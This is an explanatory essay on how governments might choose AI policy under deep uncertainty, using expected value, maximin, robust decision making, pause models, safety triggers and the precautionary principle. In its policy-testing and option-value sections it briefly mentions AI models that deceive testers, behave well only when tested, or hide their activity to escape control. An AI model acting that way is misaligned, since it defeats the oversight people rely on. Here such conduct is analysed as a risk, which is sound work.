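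This method handles most appeals from unfamiliar charities well, and it requires no arbitrary threshold. But it depends heavily on the assumption that results follow a bell curve, in which case results a million times better than usual practically never happen. A few actions in history have had results like that. In 1796 the same reasoning could have led someone to dismiss Edward Jenner's first smallpox vaccination, which began the work that eventually wiped out the disease. If exceptional results are rare but possible, people should reduce large estimates by much less.

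### Whether superintelligence is such a case

Most published estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe are far higher than the mugger's. Many informed people give several per cent. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold, though LeCun's reported figure of below 0.01% falls under it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes how people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Jones's calculation doesn't depend on future generations, because it counts only living people.

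The chance that one person's action changes the outcome may be tiny, though. *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, reports her view that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If smaller sums help in proportion, a $1,000 donation would lower it by at least 1 in 100 billion. Balfour makes this point in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* with an updated mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint and supports the request with realistic claims about humanity's future instead of magic.

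People don't usually dismiss small individual chances when many people act together. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares donations that have a tiny chance of making a difference with voting. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people call voting a mugging. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignored that chance, nobody would fire and the asteroid would almost certainly hit Earth. This is a good answer to a donor who says that one contribution is too small to matter, but it assumes that the combined effort works, which nobody has shown for AI safety spending.

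Kosonen's figure also shows why a government's position differs from a donor's. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average:

$1 billion / 80,000 = $12,500 per life

Even if the American government counted only its own 340 million or so people, it would pay about $294,000 per life saved, far less than the $10 million at which its agencies value a life, so it doesn't need to count future generations to justify the spending. A donor could instead give to a malaria charity, which prevents the death of one young child for about $3,710, according to a 2019 GiveWell estimate that Wilkinson cites. Someone who counts only living people would therefore do better to give to the malaria charity, unless AI safety work is more than three times as effective as Kosonen's cautious figure implies. Counting future people would reverse that, but the donor would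 then be relying on a minute chance of affecting an enormous number of lives.

Both results depend on how much the spending would lower the risk, which nobody has measured. If $1 billion lowered it by only 1 in 10 million, the American government could reasonably refuse, because it would be paying about $29 million for each life it expected to save.

### When nobody knows which way the effects go

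All these calculations assume that we know whether an action helps or harms. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, with no way of knowing that Adolf Hitler will be one of her distant descendants. The distant effects of an action may be much larger than its immediate ones, and we may not know whether they are good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

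In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of case. In the first, which includes the bandit's, the possibilities cancel out. He had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a great doctor, so he could act on what he knew. In the second, which Greaves called complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them.

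Work on AI safety often creates this harder problem. Paul Christiano and colleagues helped develop a method of training AI on human judgements, partly to make its behaviour match what people want. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought money and talent into the race to build more powerful ones. Christiano has argued that the benefits outweighed the harm, but others disagree. A pause has a similar problem, because it might give researchers time or push development into secret programmes.

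Counting future people makes the problem much worse. If $1 billion of research changes the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and ten thousand trillion future lives are at stake, the expected effect is 100 billion lives. That is more than a million times the 80,000 living people in the earlier calculation, but those lives might be lost instead of saved.

In 2021 Andreas Mogensen argued that if people take these distant effects seriously, and admit how vague their probabilities are, they may be unable to say that protecting children from malaria is better than granting the wishes of sick children. Some people see this as a reason to reject his assumptions. One reply is that everyone has to act anyway, so they should use their best guess, however rough. But a slight change in the guess can reverse the answer.

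Another reply is to favour actions whose distant effects are easier to predict. Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that preventing extinction is one of these, since extinction is permanent. But this assumes that humanity's future would be good overall, and people still have to work out which policies prevent extinction. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* uses a model in which the chance that today's actions still make a difference shrinks over time. Tarsney finds that the far future can still dominate the calculation, but under some plausible assumptions, only because of minute chances of enormous benefits. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has a reason to doubt the result in those cases.

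Lenman thought cluelessness was a reason to stop judging actions only by their total consequences. A government might accept that it can't predict the next million years and still have a duty to protect the people it governs. A 1% risk of extinction already means 80 million deaths on average among the 8 billion people alive today. Ministers would still have to decide whether a particular AI law would raise or lower that risk, but they could look for evidence about the next few decades.

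## Choosing when no single probability can be trusted

Suppose the ministers collect that evidence and their advisers still disagree. One adviser puts the chance that superintelligence is hard to control at 10%, another puts it at 80%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The ministers have to choose a policy anyway. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and a small table with invented numbers shows how they differ.

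Racing means developers build superintelligence as fast as they can. A conditional slow pace means they keep building but take each step only after passing safety tests. A halt means nobody builds superintelligence. A score of 0 means existential catastrophe, 50 means life roughly as it is now, and 100 means the best result anyone hopes for.

| Policy | Control is hard | Control is easy |
|---|---|---|
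| Racing | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional slow pace | 40 | 80 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 |

### Five rules for one choice

If the ministers could settle on a chance p that control is hard, they could compare expected values:

racing: 100 × (1 − p)

slow pace: 40p + 80 × (1 − p) = 80 − 40p

halt: 50

Racing ranks highest if p is below one third, the halt if p is above three quarters, and the slow pace in between. Two advisers who put p at 40% and 70% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should recommend the slow pace. They would need to settle it if they put p at 10% and 80%, because one should then recommend racing and the other the halt.

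The main objection to this rule is that it relies too heavily on a best guess. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the worry that the best policy under one probability can be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence also allows. At 30%, racing scores 70 and the slow pace 68. At 50%, racing scores 50 and the slow pace 60. A minister who races to gain two points at 30% loses ten points if the right figure was 50%.

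Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The worst scores are 0 for racing, 40 for the slow pace and 50 for the halt, so the ministers would choose the halt. But maximin ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. If the halt scored only 41 in both columns, the ministers would still choose it over the slow pace, gaining one point if control is hard but losing 39 if it is easy.

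Minimax regret compares each policy with the best in the same column. If control is hard, the best score is 50, so racing falls short by 50 and the slow pace by 10.

| Policy | Shortfall if control is hard | Shortfall if control is easy | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional slow pace | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The slow pace has the smallest maximum shortfall, so the ministers would choose it. But the answer can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme that devotes most of the economy to defences against AI and would score 100 if control is hard and 0 if it is easy. The best score in the first column is now 100, which raises the slow pace's largest shortfall to 60. The halt's is still 50, and the programme's is 100. The ministers would now choose the halt instead of the slow pace, even though they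 reject the programme that caused the change.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the best and worst outcomes, with a weight w for optimism:

score = w × best outcome + (1 − w) × worst outcome

The ministers choose the halt if w is below one quarter, racing if it is above two thirds, and the slow pace in between. With only two columns, this is the same arithmetic as expected value, with w in place of the chance that control is easy. With more columns, the two methods differ. If control might also turn out to be moderately hard, the slow pace could score 45 or 75 in that case without changing its Hurwicz score. The weight also reflects a minister's temperament rather than any evidence, so two ministers who choose differently have no evidence to offer each other for their weights.

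Maxmin expected utility uses a range of probabilities, like the imprecise probabilities described earlier. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, identified the conditions under which a person's choices follow this rule. The person works out each policy's expected value under every probability in the range and chooses the policy whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose the ministers agree only that p lies between 10% and 50%:

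| Policy | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 50% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Conditional slow pace | 76 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |

They would choose the slow pace. The rule uses only the pessimistic end of the range here, so they would choose the same pace if the range ran from 49% to 50%. If an adviser persuaded them to raise the top of the range to 80%, they would choose a halt instead. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules of this kind give extreme probabilities too much influence relative to moderate ones.

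A stricter rule avoids that problem but often gives no answer. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts the maxmin rule with one that ranks a policy above another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the range. With a range of 10% to 50%, the slow pace is better than the halt at every probability. Racing is better than the slow pace at 10% but worse at 50%, so the rule doesn't rank those two, and the ministers would have to choose between them in some other way.

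All these answers depend on the scores. When control is hard, the halt scores 50 only if everybody stops. If another country builds superintelligence anyway, with less care than the developers who stopped, the score might fall to 30. The worst scores would then be 0, 40 and 30, so maximin would favour the slow pace. The slow pace would also beat the halt in both columns, so there would be no good reason to choose the halt under any of these rules. Anyone who defends a halt as the cautious option therefore has to show that everybody would stop. But a country that ignored a halt might also overtake developers who go slowly. If that cut the slow pace's score from 40 to 20, maximin would favour the halt again.

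The table also assumes that policy can't change how hard control is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build it. The table partly reflects this, since the slow pace scores better than racing when control is hard. But if a slow pace also gave researchers time to make control easier, each policy would need its own value of p.

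### Testing a policy in thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, replaces the two columns with hundreds or thousands. Analysts build a computer model, run each policy through many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to handle those conditions and test it again. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

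Planning around one prediction can go badly wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the country's preparations had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

The best-known use of robust decision making concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would be run, which made 23,508 possible futures. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

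The simulations showed that existing management would fail in the lower part of the basin if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Planners then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. The model added the next measure in a package whenever lake levels or recent flows fell below set thresholds.

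In futures with declining supply, the two most protective packages left the fewest years with a critically low lake, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package designed to protect the environment cost about $5 billion and was less effective. A follow-up study compared these flexible packages with two fixed plans: carrying on as before, which had high regret in dry futures, and building everything, which had high regret in wet ones. The flexible packages did tolerably in both, though in some very dry futures none of them was enough.

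The Water Education Foundation (2020) reported that conditions on the river had since repeatedly been worse than its managers predicted, and that they were struggling to gain time after two rounds of temporary agreements. The Bureau still plans for many possible futures. Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) reports that the Bureau prepared 400 possible 30-year flow records for the rules that apply after 2026. It uses them to find the conditions that lead to bad results.

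Nobody knows whether robust decision making produces better results over many decades. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that researchers have studied how people use and judge the method, but its long-run effects haven't happened yet. They also worry that it may implicitly rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Suppose control is easy in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures because the analysts happened to build the set that way. Racing then succeeds in 90% of them and looks robust, but counting the futures equally means assuming they are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may be answerable.

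The method also needs a minimum acceptable score. In the original table, the slow pace and the halt both score at least 40 in each column. If the ministers raise the minimum to 45, only the halt passes, and at 60 no option passes in both columns.

Looking for failures makes just as much sense for superintelligence. Ministers can ask what would defeat each policy, such as a secret project, a model that behaves well only during tests, or a country that leaves a treaty, and revise the policy beforehand. The simulations are much harder to apply to superintelligence. Hydrologists understand how water moves through dams and can check their models against long records of flow. Nobody has a tested model of how a superintelligence behaves, so thousands of simulated futures would mostly repeat the modellers' assumptions. A reservoir also falls slowly and in public view, so managers who react late can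 still ration water, whereas a superintelligence might hide what it was doing and leave no time for repairs.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues asked what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, which let them avoid simulating AI. They wrote scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks, and rated how much various government abilities would help in each one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that result held up, a government could begin preparing before its ministers agreed on a rule.

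The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, and mobilising institutions almost disappeared from the ranking. The team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, did the rating itself and treats the ranking as an illustration.

### What waiting can teach

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open. Economists can put a value on keeping an option open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that nobody could restore after developing it. People who wait may learn what the land is worth in its natural state, and a decision-maker who ignores this chance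 to learn undervalues waiting. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

Suppose the ministers can allow racing now or wait five years, and they put the chance that control is hard at 40%. Racing now has an expected value of 60. Waiting costs 5 points because better medicine and economic growth arrive later. If the ministers learn nothing in that time, they will race anyway, for 55 points. If they learn for certain whether control is hard, they will race only if it is easy and otherwise halt:

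0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 75

The quasi-option value is the 20 points between 55 and 75. It makes waiting better than racing now, but if delay lowered the value of waiting by 25 points, to 55, the ministers should race now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument never ruled out irreversible actions. It only requires people to count what they could learn by waiting.

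Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the wait produces a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether control is hard or easy, waiting scores 65 points, still better than racing now. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a result indicating that control is hard would raise the chance of that from 40% to 50%. Racing and halting would then be equally good, so the test would be worth nothing and waiting would score 55.

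Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information that people can get while they wait from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether oil is there. The case for some development is stronger when people have to go ahead to learn. With superintelligence, researchers can study why today's models deceive their testers without building stronger ones, but they may not be able to learn how a much stronger model behaves until someone builds it. This is the main reason Bostrom proposes pausing late. It also favours slow, conditional development over a halt, provided that each step is small enough for people to survive a bad surprise.

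The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, so the calculation has to include both what waiting preserves and what is lost in the meantime, such as lives.

### When a pause lowers the risk

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a pause helps if nobody knows how productive safety research is. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Each month of running a powerful AI system adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

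Gan measures the danger as hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe is liable to happen. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.386 means 75%. For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is:

m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research cuts later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model running. The pause helps if the result is positive. Gan takes the main inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating all programming to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of that period:

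0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

By about month 16, the result is negative because the lab is already running a dangerous model and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only prolongs the exposure.

This formula assumes that the lab resumes at its old speed. In practice it would accumulate chips during the pause and could then get through the dangerous stages faster. In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, while a pause after about month 13 raises it. Gan warns that the benefit of an early pause could disappear if rushing makes each step more dangerous.

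Going slowly throughout can also backfire. One rule in the model limits research on stronger AI to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. A slow pace therefore deserves its good score in the invented table only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

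The best date for a pause depends on how well early lessons apply to later models. If they apply fully, Gan finds that pausing at the start is best. If instead safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies, the best year-long pause begins around month nine. It cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

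A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline. The deadline would allow each stage of development to arrive at most a year late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Without safety research, the final model in the example would be more than fifty times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, and the deadline allows 30. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the example assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

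Gan describes one plan that keeps them if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. The lab spends a year on safety alone, then develops at its original speed. By then it has more chips, so development uses a smaller share of them and the rest go to safety. At 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed level, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

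The guarantee resembles maximin, since it has to hold at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out. It is also weaker than it seems, because it allows a risk of up to about 4.9% a month for three companies together. An industry that stayed at that ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan does better because its risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time. These figures are only what one group's judgements imply, and the model assumes that the lab obeys and that assessors can measure the hazard.

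### Tying policy to triggers

Since nobody can yet measure monthly risk reliably, practical policies tie action to things people can observe. A company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until outside testers have approved the safeguards. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues explain that such if-then commitments settle who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

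Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, and committed Anthropic to pausing if necessary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy by July. Revisions can improve a policy, but a company that can rewrite its own trigger for pausing can also remove that trigger when it becomes burdensome.

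A trigger can also come too late. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the speed at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had said that its newest released model probably did not meet it. The two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast gives more warning, but it also brings back the disputed predictions that triggers were supposed to avoid.

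On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in release limits what the public can do with a model, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from training or using stronger models internally, where some of the known failures of control began.

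*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes other ways triggers can fail. False alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up. The Colorado study found a similar tradeoff, in which triggers that started new water projects earlier prevented more shortages but risked higher costs. Monitoring can also dwindle to occasional check-ins if nobody keeps funding it. Some companies' policies allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without any, so one careless company can weaken everyone's protection.

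People also cooperate less when they don't know where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate disaster. When players were unsure where the threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI companies publish different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

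Mengesha proposes that companies, cloud providers and governments file their if-then plans with a public authority before a crisis. The authority could find gaps and conflicts between the plans, and companies might forfeit a bond if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan was met. Smaller steps would also help, because every mistake is serious when the only options are on and off. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends measures that regulators can start early, scale up and adjust as conditions change.

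A usable trigger for the conditional slow pace would need to specify the test, the outside body that runs it, the result that activates the trigger and the action that follows. It would also need to specify what happens when the result is unclear: whether the developer carries on until someone shows that the model is dangerous, or stops until someone shows that it is safe.

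## Applying the precautionary principle

When a safety test gives an unclear result, many people would say the developer should stop until someone shows the model is safe. They often appeal to the precautionary principle. That name covers several rules, all of which require protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm is likely. Some of these rules would ban superintelligence, while others would require little more than better monitoring.

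### Harm, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson observed in 2002 that versions of the principle share three parts: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that the harm might happen, and a response. Two well-known versions differ mainly in the harm and the response.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | "Serious or irreversible" damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" |
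| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make those who want the activity prove their case |

The precautionary rule in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, rules out only one reason for inaction. Applied to AI, it would not let a government justify doing nothing on the grounds that the danger is unproven, but would let it do so on the grounds that every available measure costs too much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% could accept this rule as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

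A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up the Wingspread statement in Wisconsin. Under it, even a small threat to health requires action, and the people proposing an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

The burden of proof decides what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. In the United States, a company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. For most industrial chemicals, under a 1976 law, regulators had to show that a substance was dangerous. In 1989 they tried to ban most asbestos products, after decades of evidence that asbestos causes cancer. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the regulators hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The evidence about superintelligence is likely to stay less conclusive than the evidence about asbestos, so whichever side has to prove its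 case will probably lose for years.

### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that closes its nuclear plants as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) studied Japan after the Fukushima accident of 2011. When the country shut down its reactors, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. The paper estimated that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident itself.

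Wingspread's rule fails in the same way for superintelligence. Building it might kill everyone, but not building it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured, or let a less careful country build it first. Both choices threaten human health, so the rule forbids both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only the risk that comes most easily to mind. People worried about superintelligence tend to apply the principle to the technology, but accelerationists could apply it just as sincerely to regulation.

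Sunstein kept a narrower rule for catastrophes. If the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, officials may reasonably guard against it first. They still have to weigh the precaution's expense and other drawbacks, including any new danger it creates, and choose the least burdensome measure that works.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein added that some technologies with a catastrophic worst case also offer what he calls miracles, huge benefits whose probability is equally unknown. Superintelligence is one such technology, so ministers can't use his narrower rule to decide whether to stop. The rule does favor strict testing over a worldwide ban if testing would protect people equally well, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would.

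### Gardiner's conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when people should follow maximin and choose the option with the least bad worst case. He took three conditions from John Rawls and applied them to climate change. People must have good reason to distrust the probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner also requires the outcomes to be realistic, which excludes threats like the mugger's magic powers.

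Superintelligence comes close to meeting the first condition, since there is no agreed way to choose among estimates that run from almost 0% to almost 100%. But probabilities can be uncertain and still useful. If all the credible estimates lay between 5% and 20%, ministers could compare most policies without maximin. People at the extremes, such as Yudkowsky and LeCun, would also deny that the condition holds, because they trust their own arguments enough to reach a decision without a special rule for ignorance.

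The second condition is the hardest to meet. A successful halt guarantees roughly the life people have now, and Jones's work suggests that a comfortable person gains little from becoming fifty times richer. But few people with a fatal illness would say they care little about a cure for ageing.

The length of the restriction matters a great deal. A permanent ban gives up all the gains from superintelligence for everyone, while a ten-year delay gives them up only for people who die or suffer during those ten years. That is still a large loss, but a delay comes much closer than a ban to meeting the second condition.

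Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition. But the cautious option must also avoid an unacceptable outcome, and halting development avoids one only if everyone stops.

Sunstein objects that these conditions make the principle almost trivial, because nobody needs a special rule to refuse a dangerous gamble with little to gain. He is right when the probabilities are known, but the conditions help when they aren't, because two people who can't agree on a p(doom) can instead argue about what we would lose by delaying.

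### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for risks of "ruin", by which they mean harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be recovered from. A gambler can accept many small losses because good and bad luck average out over time, but one who loses everything has to stop playing, so later wins can't make up for the loss. Taleb and colleagues therefore reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take them.

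Their argument relies on repetition. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin and people take it n times, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each new generation of AI models has a 0.5% chance of ending humanity. A company might call that acceptable for any one model, but after 40 generations the risk is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18%

With enough generations of models, ruin becomes almost certain. This is a good reason to judge a policy by all the models it allows, not just the next one.

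However, ruin doesn't become certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If safety research halved the danger with each generation, the risks would be 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and the total would always stay below 1%. The argument supports requiring each step to be safer than the last, which is a weaker demand than requiring no risk.

Critics also dispute how Taleb and colleagues decide what counts as ruin. They treated nuclear accidents as local harms that ordinary risk management can handle, but genetically modified crops as a possible threat to all life. Many plant scientists think this is backwards, since conventional breeding also spreads new combinations of genes. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that eating engineered crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues argue that a clean record proves little about rare disasters.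 Even so, they classify a risk before they analyze it, and the classification largely determines the result. People who see AI as a normal technology will class its harms as local and manageable, like nuclear accidents, while people who expect it to escape human control will class it as a risk of ruin.

Humanity may also face ruin without superintelligence. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases together have a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. If launching it carries a one-off risk of 10%, going without it would carry a greater total risk after about 53 years. Waiting ten years would add a risk of only about 2%, so it would improve the chance of survival if it cut the launch risk from 10% to below about 8%.

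### What delay costs, and three replies

The most serious objection to precaution is that people die waiting for cures that AI might have brought sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Bostrom counts deaths like these in full when he calculates the best date to launch superintelligence.

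Precaution has probably led to deaths before. Scientists engineered golden rice around 2000 to supply vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children. Regulation and opposition delayed the rice for two decades. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that ten years of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India. Opponents answer that children can also get vitamin A from supplements and a better diet.

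Defenders of delay reply first that it is reversible, while extinction isn't, because a government can lift a ban next year if it turns out to be unnecessary. Delay is reversible for humanity but not for the people who die in the meantime, and restrictions can last much longer than lawmakers planned. The reply is convincing only if the restriction has an end that people could realistically reach.

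A second reply concerns consent. A dying patient may agree to an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing him, but he can't agree to that risk on behalf of everyone in the hospital. Most people would say that a developer who endangers bystanders does something worse than a government that withholds a cure nobody has yet invented. But sick people haven't consented to a ban either, so this reply is a clearer argument for letting the public decide than for any particular decision.

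The third reply is that people can get many of the benefits without superintelligence. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists once spent years working out by experiment. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, but the system can't plan, write software or run a company.

This reply can greatly reduce the cost of waiting. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, and narrower AI could prevent 20 million of the same 31 million:

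cost of a year's delay without narrower AI: 31 million lives

cost with it: 31 − 20 = 11 million lives

Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.39 percentage points in the first case, or 0.14 in the second. Nobody knows how much can be done with narrower AI. General models solved the great mathematical problems of 2026, which suggests that some benefits are hard to get from specialised tools. But those models already exist, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have to cover them.

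### One optimist is enough

Precaution also has to allow for the number of developers, because the most optimistic one can decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this problem, the unilateralist's curse, with the release of rabbits in Australia. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

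Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 67%

Each developer has only a 20% chance of error, yet the system will probably be released. Each would have to cut that chance to about 4.4% to bring the combined risk back down to 20%.

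The rule for combining their judgements matters as much as the judgements. If the five decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for a release to happen, and the chance of that is 5.8%. The figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would be 20% under either rule.

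Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, leave the decision to the group or require stronger evidence before acting. The last option resembles how a sensible company bids for an oil field. The winning bidder has usually overestimated the field's value, because every rival valued it lower, so the company offers less than its own estimate. A developer can likewise ask what it would believe if every equally informed rival had decided against release. In one of the paper's models, the estimated benefit a person should require before acting almost doubles when the group grows from two people to four.

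The curse also works in reverse when any one developer can block a release. If all five developers must approve a safe and useful system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it. Such a rule therefore stops harmful systems but also many good ones.

### A prohibition and a moving limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. It says governments should lift the ban only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and stay in control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. A signatory stressed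 in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

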